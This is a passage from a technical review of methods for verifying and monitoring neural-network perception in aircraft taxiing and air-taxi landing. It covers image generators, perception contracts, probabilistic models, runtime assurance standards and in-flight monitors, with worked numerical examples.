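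In January 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague used geometry to design the estimator itself. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, build an image generator that needs no training, because its parameters come from the camera's focal length and the shape of a flat target. It projects the target's corners onto the sensor, works out which pixels lie inside each shape, and combines the shapes into a black-and-white image. The researchers use these images to train a pose estimator and to calculate a bound ε on its error:

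‖true pose − estimated pose‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for every pose in a stated region, including poses absent from training. It requires the whole target to be in view and the real image to differ from the calculated one by no more than a fixed allowance for pixel noise. Different poses must also produce different images, unless the poses are very close together. A helipad's letter H, for example, looks the same after a half-turn, so two opposite headings produce the same image of it. Engineers would have to restrict the permitted headings or add a compass.

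In tests on real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, the estimates agreed with the certified bound. However, a landing camera delivers colour photographs, so other software would have to turn each one into a clean black-and-white image of the marking. If that software is a trained network, the guarantee depends on a component it doesn't cover.

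### Generating the image with a network

Where geometry is not enough, a trained network can imitate the camera. Akinwande and colleagues describe how Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing benchmark in 2022 by training an image generator on pictures from the X-Plane simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that account for differences between pictures taken in the same state. Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because a smaller network is easier to verify.

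Katz and colleagues joined the generator to the perception network and divided the starting states, up to 10 metres and 10° either way, into 128 × 128 cells, each about 16 centimetres wide and covering 0.16° of heading. For each cell, a tool bounds the steering command over every image the generator can produce, and the equations of motion then give the states the aircraft can reach next. Katz and colleagues verified the benchmark this way, and Cai and colleagues later verified it with another method.

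The images are only 8 by 16 pixels, however. Katz and colleagues let each random number range from −0.8 to 0.8, but the numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell from that range whether the proof covers a wet taxiway at dusk.

Geng and colleagues remove the random numbers, so their deterministic world model produces exactly one image for each state and the tool has less variation to bound. They cover small patches of training images and measure how much the controller's command changes, which shows which pixels matter. Training then gives those pixels more weight and penalises the generator when its image leads to a different command than the real image does.

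They tested the model on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, none involving aircraft. On all four, its output was closer to the camera's images than that of a generator that used random numbers, and the calculated range of each safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The camera and controller networks still caused 67% to 78% of the remaining excess width on average, and their share rose as the starting box grew.

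The model, however, covers only one appearance of each scene. A real photograph will never match its single image exactly, so engineers would have to add an error margin before the proof could apply to a real camera. Geng and colleagues also found that giving too much weight to matching the commands made the generator fit the controller rather than the camera. Engineers would need to recheck a surrogate trained that way whenever the controller changed.

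Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but connect it to measurable conditions such as lighting. They train the generator on images with known conditions, so a range of its inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions. This suits an air taxi better because it has to land in changing light. On the taxiing images, one of their generators scored 0.904 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The verified generator from Katz and colleagues, which is nearly the same size, scored 0.849. The condition inputs brighten, dim or shift whole layers of the picture, so they probably represent a change in overall light better than a shadow moving across the taxiway.

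The researchers compared images for taxiing but ran their verification only on the braking car. With an existing greyscale generator, they settled all 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells unsettled. The verification took 1,043 hours of GPU time. Most of the failures are weak evidence about perception, because even full braking could not stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states. With a world model generating colour images, the researchers settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

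### Error limits that vary by region

Engineers can avoid modelling images by using a perception contract, which limits the estimation error in each region of the state space. They derive the limits from the controller and the equations of motion so that the aircraft stays safe as long as every estimate meets its limit. They then check the network against these limits.

Suppose a taxiway extends 8 metres either side of the centreline, and the steering removes half the estimated distance from the line at each step. If the aircraft is p metres from the line and the network's estimate of its position is wrong by at most E metres, the aircraft ends the step at most (p + E) ÷ 2 metres away. It stays on the taxiway if p + E is no more than 16. The network can be wrong by up to 16 metres when the aircraft is on the centreline, 12 metres when it is 4 metres away, and 8 metres when it is at the edge.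 At the edge, this means the estimate must not put the aircraft on the wrong side of the line.

If every estimate meets these limits, each step that starts on the taxiway also ends on it, so the aircraft never leaves it, however long it taxis. The example ignores heading, which a real contract would have to include. But it shows that one accuracy figure for the whole taxiway is a poor requirement, because the limits are tightest at the edge, where TaxiNet is least accurate.

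Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* presents a way to derive such limits automatically for TaxiNet. The analysis leaves the network out of the model and allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. It then calculates the weakest assumption about those estimates that keeps the aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35° of its direction. Any network that satisfies the assumption is safe in the model, and any that violates it can lead to an unsafe state.

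For example, suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side and pointing outwards by more than 11.66°. With three bands each for position and heading, the network can give nine combinations of estimates, and six of them lead to an unsafe state. The aircraft stays safe if both estimates are right, or if one is right and the other wrongly falls in the middle band. When training a network, a developer could put more effort into avoiding the six unsafe combinations than the two harmless errors.

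*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li and colleagues, 2023) applied contracts to vision-based landing. It is still difficult to show that a network satisfies its contract on images nobody has collected. Pasareanu doubts that formal verification can do this for large networks and proposes monitoring the estimates in flight instead. A certified bound like the one from Santa Cruz and colleagues could help, because engineers could compare ε directly with the limit for each region.

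### Turning error rates into a probability of failure

A contract is of little use for analyzing a network that occasionally breaks it. A Markov chain, which assigns a probability to each move from one state to the next, can turn such a network's error rates into a probability of failure.

Suppose an aircraft on the centreline drifts off it with probability 0.02 at each step. Once off the line, it either recovers, with probability 0.90, or leaves the taxiway, with probability 0.10. If a, b and d are the probabilities that it is now on the line, off the line and off the taxiway, the probabilities after the next step are

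a′ = 0.98a + 0.90b

b′ = 0.02a

d′ = d + 0.10b

An aircraft that starts on the line has left the taxiway with probability 0.002 after two steps and about 0.018, or 1.8%, after ten.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, from NASA, Boeing and two universities, obtained their probabilities by running TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counting how often the network predicted each band of position and heading for each true band. The heading counts give the following rates.

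| True heading | Images | Network says straight | Network says left | Network says right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, the controller uses the estimated bands to choose left, right or straight ahead, and a simple description of the aircraft's motion gives its next position and heading. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to failure. The size of the table depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method works for very large networks. One calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

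Their published rates and model imply that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves. Almost all of this comes from one path:

- The aircraft turns right by mistake, usually because the network reports a straight heading as a left one (probability 0.266).
- It carries straight on instead of turning back (0.199).
- It carries straight on again and leaves the taxiway (0.172).

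A failure rate of 0.9% would be far too high for an aircraft, but the model exaggerates the effect of each mistake, because a single wrong command can move the aircraft a whole band sideways. The calculation is more useful for showing developers which error to fix first, in this case reading a straight heading as a left one.

The method also assumes that the images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that the mix of images doesn't change over time. Rare errors are a particular problem. TaxiNet never placed any of the 1,027 images from the outermost bands on the wrong side of the line, so the chain gives that error a probability of zero. But by the zero-failure rule, 1,027 independent images are only enough to rule out error rates above about 0.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but left out the transitions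 that never occurred in their data. That calculation was much slower and exceeded a two-hour limit for horizons longer than four steps.

### Errors with a common cause

In the taxiway example, suppose glare from a low sun affects successive images. The aircraft still drifts off the line with probability 0.02, but once it has drifted, the network tends to repeat its mistake. The probability of recovery therefore falls to 0.50, and the probability of leaving the taxiway rises to 0.50. The probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway after ten steps is about 8.6%, almost five times the earlier figure.

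Pooling the data would hide this. Suppose a fifth of all runs take place in glare, and the aircraft always recovers in the other four-fifths. The pooled recovery rate is then 0.90, and from this the chain predicts that 1.8% of runs will fail. The prediction is close to the true average of 1.7%, but it does not show that every failure occurs in glare, or that the operator could prevent them all by not taxiing in low sun.

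Pooling can also make the average badly wrong when a failure requires several errors in a row. The TaxiNet path above needs three wrong commands, and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.9%. If one cause produced all three, they could occur together as often as the rarest of them, about 17% of the time. The risk could then be about nineteen times higher even though every rate in the error tables stayed the same.

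*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright data set, but for only 53.87% in a dark one. A table pooled from equal numbers of both would show about 73%, which is far from the accuracy on either set.

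Their method makes a Markov chain for each condition and joins the chains in sequence, for example 20 steps in bright light followed by 10 in the dark. If P is the table of probabilities for one step, the table for the whole run is

P(bright)²⁰ × P(dark)¹⁰

They also derive rules that bound the probability of failure when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, such as when clouds pass over an airport. This clearly improves on a single table, but it only covers conditions that an expert has identified and collected images for. Within each condition, the chain still treats errors on successive images as independent given the aircraft's state. A long skid mark that looks like a centreline would break that assumption in any light.

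### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Error rates measured from a limited number of images are uncertain. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) account for this uncertainty by replacing each estimated probability with a confidence interval. This turns the Markov chain into an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP). PRISM then searches the intervals for the combination of values that makes failure most likely.

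For instance, suppose the data show only that the aircraft drifts off the centreline with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and then leaves the taxiway with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The worst values give a 3.9% chance of leaving within ten steps, compared with 1.8% for the single estimates of 0.02 and 0.10. The analysis can also assign a range above zero, instead of exactly zero, to an error that never appeared in the data.

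The resulting guarantee has two parts. The intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α, and if they do, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Collecting more images narrows the intervals and usually raises 1 − β.

Peper and colleagues then check whether the guarantee still applies in new surroundings. They collect fresh data there and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. They tested this on a simulated vehicle steering towards a point whose position it could only estimate. In four tests with unchanged surroundings, the typical probability was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a large constant error added to the estimates, it was 0 every time, and the share of successful runs fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

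The check clearly detects a disastrous change. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't establish whether they counted as outside the model, so the study doesn't show how well the check detects the moderate changes that are more likely at an airport. The calculation is also cautious. It guaranteed success in only 58% of runs with unchanged surroundings, although all the real runs succeeded.

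A more serious weakness for aviation is that the overall score is the median across all states. Half the states could match the new surroundings badly without lowering it. On a taxiway, the few states near the edge matter most, so engineers should report their scores separately. Peper and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill, but not on an aircraft.

### An air taxi landing on a rooftop

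*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Bansal, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a complete vertical landing in which a trained detector chooses where to land. NASA's University Leadership Initiative helped fund the study, which simulates the MiniHawk, a small tiltrotor drone, above a photorealistic city. A network trained on labelled images of helipads draws a box around the pad, and the centre of the box becomes the landing target. A planner finds a path to the target, and an ordinary autopilot follows it.

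The researchers compared five scenarios. The pad is on a roof 29 metres above the ground. In the scenarios without another aircraft in the way, the drone starts 70 to 80 metres above the ground and within 5 metres of the pad's centre along each horizontal axis.

| Scenario | Source of the pad's position | Aircraft in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known exactly | No |
| 2 | Known with a random error (standard deviation 1.5 m in each horizontal direction) | No |
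| 3 | As in scenario 2 | Yes, hovering at 60 m |
| 4 | Detector | No |
| 5 | Detector | Yes, hovering at 60 m and hiding the pad |

For each scenario, they simulated ten landings from random starting points. A tool called Verse, which treats the simulator as a black box, used these paths to estimate a shape enclosing every path the aircraft could take over 100 seconds. In all five scenarios, the shape ended on the pad and avoided the obstacles. With another aircraft in the way, the shape was narrower in one horizontal direction when the detector chose the target than under the assumed random error. The researchers attribute this to the detector's errors being less spread out than the random errors in scenario 3.

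The study shows that engineers can analyse the camera, detector, planner and autopilot of a vertical landing together, but it is weak evidence that the landing system is safe. Ten successful landings are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Verse's estimate comes with a probabilistic guarantee, but it rests on the same ten paths. The researchers also removed a few runs in which the simulated drone became unstable, because they judged that the simulator's arithmetic had caused the instability. They were probably right, but removing runs by hand could also remove a real failure, so a safety case would need a rule for excluding runs that is fixed in advance.

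Several assumptions also made the task easier. The system knew the height of the pad and the positions of all obstacles, and the other aircraft never moved. When that aircraft was present, the researchers chose a smaller starting area so that the drone would always pass the aircraft on the same side. If some paths had gone left and others right, a single shape enclosing them all would have included the aircraft and produced a false alarm. The usual solution is to divide the starting area and analyse each part separately, but the researchers couldn't do this because of how they sampled the paths beforehand.

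Bansal and colleagues planned to add moving aircraft, then test on real hardware and fly the MiniHawk outdoors. The real drone uses the same autopilot software as the simulated one, which should make simulated and real flights easier to compare. Sayan Mitra, who co-wrote the study, later worked on the interval method with Peper and colleagues, who plan to apply it to drone racing and to fixed-wing landing by camera. For vertical landing, the method could test whether a model built in one place still applies in another, which the 2024 study did not do.

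### Checking the stand-ins against real images

All these methods can use the same basic evidence, real images taken from surveyed positions, but they differ in what the images have to confirm.

| Method | What it guarantees | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric camera model | A bound on the pose error, or safe motion, for every pose in a stated region | Count the pixels that differ between each real image and the calculated one |
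| Image generator or world model | No unsafe state is reachable with any image the generator can produce | See whether the network's answer to each real image lies within its range of answers to generated images for the same state |
| Perception contract | Safe motion as long as every error stays within its limit | Compare estimates with surveyed positions in each region |
| Markov chain | A probability of failure, if the error rates are right and the errors are independent | Measure the rates again, and look for errors that persist across images |
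| Interval MDP | A worst-case probability of failure, with stated confidence in the data | Calculate the probability that new error rates lie inside the intervals |
| Reachable sets from simulated flights (Verse) | Paths stay inside the calculated shape, with a probabilistic guarantee | Fly the same approaches and see whether any path leaves the shape |

To evaluate a generator, comparing the network's outputs is more useful than comparing images. A convincing generated image can still lead the network to produce a dangerous command, and small visible flaws don't necessarily make the command wrong. If the outputs stay within range throughout a run, and the equations of motion are accurate, the aircraft's real path must lie inside the reachable sets the tool calculated.

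The check is still a statistical test, so the zero-failure rule limits the claims it can support, even with a faster or more exact verifier.

Engineers can at least collect this evidence with a pilot in control. They can measure how close each estimate came to its limit, so they may see margins shrinking before anything goes wrong. But the most important images come from the edges, and good pilots stay near the centreline. Only 9% of the TaxiNet images came from the two outermost bands, so engineers would have to ask pilots to taxi off-centre, in bright light and in glare.

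## Monitoring perception in flight and falling back safely

Testing, proof and closed-loop analysis all leave some chance that a learned detector will be wrong on a particular approach. A runtime monitor checks for errors in flight and hands control to a simpler system when it finds one. Engineers then have to show that the monitor detects dangerous errors early enough and that the aircraft has a safe fallback, instead of showing that the network is always right.

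### An unproved function under supervision

In a runtime assurance system, an unverified function, such as a learned detector and the planner that uses it, normally guides the aircraft. A monitor repeatedly checks that function's output, the aircraft's motion, or both. A verified backup has a safe command ready, and a switching rule gives the backup control early enough to keep the aircraft safe.

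Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea in *ASTM F3269* to a 1998 design for control systems called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, later described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Airliners already use a version of it. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

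A backup can recover the aircraft only from some states, so the aircraft must switch to it before leaving those states. Engineers can calculate the boundary of those states before the flight. Alternatively, the aircraft's computer can calculate in real time which states the aircraft could reach next and switch to the backup if any of them is unsafe, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

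Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the monitor, the switching logic and the backup to a high standard. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup and has the aircraft check each path the backup proposes during the flight, so the aircraft can always revert to the latest path that passed. For an air taxi, that path would often be a climb away from the pad. The climb is safe only if the aircraft has accurate positions for buildings and other traffic, so this approach also needs trustworthy perception.

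### The latest safe moment to switch

An air taxi descending vertically at v metres per second has to stop above an obstacle. If L is the delay between the sensor reading and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration, the aircraft needs a distance of

D = v × L + v² ÷ 2a

The aircraft must be at least D metres above the obstacle when it takes the reading that triggers the switch, and at least v² ÷ 2a metres above it when it starts braking.

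Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, give realistic values for the deceleration *a*. Their simulated air taxi could decelerate at about 4.25 m/s² in light wind. They estimated 1.34 m/s² for a fully loaded aircraft in stronger wind with two failed engines. The table assumes a delay of half a second.

| Descent speed | Deceleration | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total (D) |
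|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.25 m/s² | 2.5 m | 2.9 m | 5.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.34 m/s² | 2.5 m | 9.3 m | 11.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 4.25 m/s² | 5.0 m | 11.8 m | 16.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.34 m/s² | 5.0 m | 37.3 m | 42.3 m |

If a van 2 metres high is parked on the pad, an aircraft descending at 10 m/s with the weaker braking needs a reading from at least 44.3 metres above the pad. If the first reading came at 30 metres, the aircraft would still be descending at about 6 m/s when it hit the van.

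The sensor also has to detect the obstacle from that far away. Bansal and colleagues use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and count an obstacle as certain to be detected when two neighbouring beams hit it. With beams 1° apart, this guarantees detection of an object 1 metre across from 28.6 metres, and of one half a metre across from 14.3 metres. Setting D equal to the detection range R gives the highest safe speed:

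v = √(a²L² + 2aR) − aL

With the weaker braking and the same half-second delay, the limit is 8.1 m/s for the larger object and 5.6 m/s for the smaller one. The smallest obstacle in the requirements therefore limits how fast every air taxi may descend, even when the pad is clear.

### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a set of requirements, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21). This 2021 edition replaced the first, from 2017. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says that parts may apply to crewed ones.

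The standard uses two limits. Crossing the outer one means the system has failed, and crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, activates the backup. The gap between them must leave enough room to recover. In the van example, the outer limit is the van's roof and the inner one is 42.3 metres above it. Designers must account for the full time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard also recommends that they set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching to and from the backup.

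Designers also have to calculate the system's coverage. If Bᵢ is the set of conditions in which backup i can keep the aircraft safe, and Mⱼ is the set in which monitor j can detect misbehaviour, the coverage is

(B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

For example, if the only monitor needs 1 kilometre of visibility and the only backup needs 15% of the battery, the aircraft may use the system only when it has both. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, say that designers must add a monitor or backup for any conditions the existing ones don't cover, or prohibit operation in those conditions.

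Runtime assurance does not relax the safety standard. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the unproved function would have needed assurance level A, the monitor, switch and backup need level A instead. The backup must also use only assured data, which is demanding for perception. A backup that climbs away can rely on conventional altitude and speed sensors, but one that lands has to know where a clear pad is, which the network was meant to provide.

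This design lets developers change the unproved function after certification with less rework, which would make retraining much cheaper. But a retrained network makes different mistakes from its predecessor even when its score is the same, so engineers would still have to check that the monitor catches the new mistakes.

### Generating monitors with Copilot

A monitor is software too, and a programming mistake could disable it. NASA dates its monitor generator, Copilot, to a research programme that began in 2008. Engineers write a rule in a compact language that treats each sensor as a stream of values over time, and Copilot translates the rule into a C program. According to Hackage, a library that distributes the tool, the generated code runs in constant memory and time, so engineers can bound its delay. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes how NASA engineers can generate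 monitors from requirements written in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English with a precise meaning.

One such rule checks whether a drone is keeping well clear of another aircraft. If s is the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and v is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest is

t = −(s · v) ÷ |v|²

An aircraft 1,200 metres ahead and closing at 60 m/s is t = 20 seconds away. The drone breaks the horizontal part of the rule if the other aircraft is already too close or will pass too close within a set time. The monitor raises an alarm when the drone also breaks a similar vertical rule.

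*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program behaves as the rule requires. The tool proved the central condition for the well-clear monitor in less than a second. It also exposed several faults in Copilot that have since been corrected, including a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. NASA's Langley centre has flown monitors checked this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

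The proof assumes that the compiler works correctly. It covers the translation of the rule, but not the rule itself or the data fed into it. If a learned detector supplies the other aircraft's position and misses the aircraft, even a perfectly programmed monitor will not issue an alert. Perception therefore needs monitors that can detect when the data are wrong.

### Unfamiliar conditions and images

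*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts perception monitors by what they check and compares them on runway detection. Some check that the flight is inside its operational design domain, some reject images unlike the training data, and others look for abnormal behaviour in the network's internal states and outputs.

Ordinary instruments can handle much of the domain check. The time and the aircraft's position determine the sun's angle, and the navigation system gives the distance to the pad.

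Software that detects unfamiliar images, known as out-of-distribution detection, often works on numbers from inside the network. Engineers record these numbers, z, for the training images and calculate their mean m and covariance C, which describes how they vary together. For a new image, the software calculates

d² = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

and raises an alarm if d, the Mahalanobis distance, is too large. With a single number that has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is at a distance of 3.

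An unfamiliar image, such as one of a freshly painted pad, may cause the network no error. A suitcase on a familiar pad, however, may barely change d. Such a monitor is better at detecting a change of surroundings, such as snow, than at detecting a small obstacle.

Another method runs several networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. The networks need to differ, because identical copies would fail together and raise no alarm. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is software faults common to every copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Networks trained separately on the same images are only a little more diverse than identical copies, because the same cases are missing from all their training.

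### Predicted uncertainty and RAIM

A network can also report how uncertain it is. For each runway corner, it outputs a position and a standard deviation σ. In one dimension, training minimises

½ (e ÷ σ)² + ln σ

where e is the actual error. For an error of 2 pixels, the result is 2.0 if σ is 1 pixel, 1.2 if σ is 2, and 1.5 if σ is 4. The network therefore does best when σ matches the typical size of its errors. But it learns this from its training images, and *GURU* cites evidence that predicted uncertainty becomes less reliable when the data change, which is when the aircraft most needs a warning.

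A method from satellite navigation adds a check based on geometry. A satellite receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. With a fifth, it can test whether all the measurements fit one position. This is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In August 2025, researchers at Stanford and Airbus adapted it to landing in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. For each image:

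1. The network estimates the position and σ of all four runway corners.
2. Software finds the pose that fits them best, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
3. It calculates where the surveyed corners should appear from that pose.
4. It divides each difference from the network's estimate by σ, then squares and adds the results.
5. If the total is above a threshold T, it rejects the image.

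Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. If the errors are normally distributed with the predicted standard deviations, the test statistic for a correct image exceeds the threshold T with probability e^(−T/2). A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires T = 18.4.

The researchers trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261. The network they studied most closely had an average error of 0.80 pixels. Its predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest raising them by about 20%. If the true errors were 20% wider than predicted, the monitor's false alarm rate at T = 18.4 would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 17 in 10,000.

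To test the check, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, an error the network had made on one image. The totals for the altered images were clearly separate from those for ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the check can catch one large error of this kind, but the study did not test a range of smaller ones. The researchers also split the images into training and test sets at random, so the network may have trained on some of the runways it was tested on. That could make its uncertainties look more reliable than they would be at a new airport.

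The check fails when the corners are wrong in a consistent way. If all four shift ten pixels to the left, a camera with the earlier focal length of 887 pixels appears to have turned by 0.6°. If the network mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the intended one, the corners fit perfectly. A compass could expose the false turn and a satellite position could expose the wrong runway, because neither depends on the image.

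### A second detector that engineers can analyse

Comparing the network with a different sensor and algorithm addresses some of these shared errors. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, a learned system plans and flies the landing while a separate safety layer checks for obstacles with a downward-facing lidar. The safety layer uses no neural network. It compares neighbouring laser points and reports an obstacle where the surface turns too sharply. Directly below the aircraft, it reports one if

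aircraft altitude − pad altitude − measured range > H

where H is a set height. If an obstacle is in the landing path and the learned detector has not reported it, the safety layer waits until the aircraft needs the remaining distance to stop, then stops it in a hover. Waiting gives the learned system time to detect the obstacle and avoid it.

The researchers simulated landings from 100 metres up. They placed an obstacle 50 metres above the ground, either directly below the aircraft or 2 or 3 metres to one side. The aircraft stopped above the obstacle when it was directly below or 2 metres to the side. At 3 metres, the obstacle was outside the landing path and the aircraft landed normally. No simulation ended in a collision.

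Their main improvement was to estimate the available braking during flight instead of always assuming the worst case. This cut the time for an unobstructed landing by 34%, but the researchers acknowledge that it carries a risk. At the earlier detection range of 28.6 metres, a deceleration of 4.25 m/s² permits a descent at 13.6 m/s. If a gust and engine failures suddenly reduced the deceleration to 1.34 m/s², the aircraft would need about 76 metres to stop.

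The study did not run a learned detector, but treated every obstacle that the lidar found as one the network had missed. It therefore tested the backup but not how often the two detectors would disagree. Bansal's 2024 study used a trained detector to find the pad, but gave the system the positions of all obstacles. Neither study measures how well learned obstacle detection and an independent check work together.

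Fog can weaken a camera and a lidar together, and laser pulses may not return from transparent or very absorbent surfaces.

### Looking inside the network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examine a network's internal numbers for signs that it relies on how a simulator's images look. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to locate runway corners in LARD 2.0 images. The network describes each patch with 384 numbers.

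They then used K-SVD to find 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, in those numbers, so that combining at most eight atoms approximately reproduces each patch. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, others to a simulator's textures. To sort the atoms automatically, they measured how often each one was active in each of four image sources. They labelled the half whose rates varied least across the sources "content" and the other half "style".

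The content atoms accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance, a score that combines how strongly an atom affects the corner estimates with how active it is. This is encouraging, but it is less than the "almost all" stated in the paper's abstract. Some of the 82% may also reflect how often content atoms appear rather than a preference for them, because common atoms score higher. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on content almost as much (80%), but its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Reliance on content may be necessary for a trustworthy network, but here it did not show which network was more accurate.

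The labels also depend on the image sources. The researchers note that if all four sources shared a feature such as clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies would be labeled as content.

They also built a monitor that rejects an image if too few of the useful atoms are active. It needs only 34 atoms, 78% of which are content atoms. They tested it on image crops that contained either the whole runway or none of its corners. The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning that it would rank a random crop with the whole runway above a random crop with no corners 96% of the time.

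That is too low for use on every frame. If the scores for both kinds of crop followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with one false alarm in 10,000 frames would reject only about 11% of the crops without runway corners. A threshold that rejected 99% of those crops would also reject 44% of the good ones. Detecting that a corner is three pixels out of place is also harder than telling these two kinds of crop apart. For now, the method is more useful to engineers examining a network before flight than as a safeguard in flight.

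### Missed errors and false alarms

If a network makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 10,000 and a monitor catches 99% of these errors, one gets through on

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

or 1 approach in a million. At four landings per flight hour, that is still 4,000 times the airliner limit if every such error is catastrophic. The figure also assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch an unusual or severe error as an ordinary one.

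Both assumptions can fail. If a tenth of dangerous errors are of an unusual kind and the monitor catches only half of those, about six errors per million approaches get through instead of one. Severity can matter more. If only one dangerous error in a hundred would cause a crash, there would be one crash per million approaches without a monitor. If the 1% of errors that the monitor misses are the ones that cause crashes, the crash rate stays the same. This could happen with a RAIM-style check if the worst errors were the consistent ones, such as choosing the wrong runway.

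Measuring the 99% is also difficult. Under the zero-failure rule, the monitor has to catch about 300 dangerous errors without missing any. At one error per 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would take about 3 million approaches. Engineers therefore create errors artificially, as in the 184-metre test, but this only shows how well the monitor catches the errors they thought of.

Making the monitor more sensitive increases false alarms. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per frame sounds low, but an approach of 600 frames has a probability of

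1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.058

of at least one false alarm, if they are independent. The aircraft would abort about 6% of its approaches for no reason, and only about one alarm in 590 would be real.

Requiring alarms on two frames in a row would nearly eliminate independent false alarms and add only a thirtieth of a second of delay at 30 frames per second, but it does little against glare that lasts for many frames. Another option is to raise the threshold, T. In the RAIM-style check, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 600,000 means raising T from 18.4 to 26.6, which increases the smallest error that the check catches about half the time by only 20%. This is worthwhile if errors follow the predicted bell curves far into the tails, where engineers have the least data.

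### Whether a monitor escapes the specification problem

Goodloe argues that a monitor needs a specification too. Scott, Goodloe and colleagues, who worked on the Copilot proofs, distinguish verifying that a monitor's code is correct from validating that its rule is the right one.

A monitor can check conditions that every correct answer must meet. For example, the four detected runway corners must fit a rectangle of known size, and a clear pad must be at its surveyed height. Engineers can write both rules exactly without defining what a runway or a suitcase on the pad looks like.

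Such rules can reject wrong answers, but an answer that passes them may still be wrong. In the lidar check, Bansal and colleagues set H equal to the size of the smallest obstacle the aircraft must detect. If H is 1 metre, the height check misses a suitcase 30 centimetres high directly below the aircraft. Lowering H would catch it, but small altitude errors would then cause more false alarms. Monitors therefore reduce the specification problem to the dangerous errors that no simple rule excludes, and there may still be many of these for obstacles.

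### When there is nowhere safe to go

An air taxi low on battery over a city may have no safe fallback. The vertical-landing design ends in a hover, which uses energy quickly. Bansal and colleagues say that a person has to intervene, perhaps remotely, if the obstacle stays on the pad and the learned system still does not detect it. Brat, Ellis and Brandt, in *AI/ML Assurance*, list remote operation as a failover plan that NASA has studied, but an operator responsible for several aircraft may not be free in time. A German cargo-drone project described by Nagarajan and colleagues ends the flight over unpopulated ground, but that would not work for an air taxi carrying passengers over a city.

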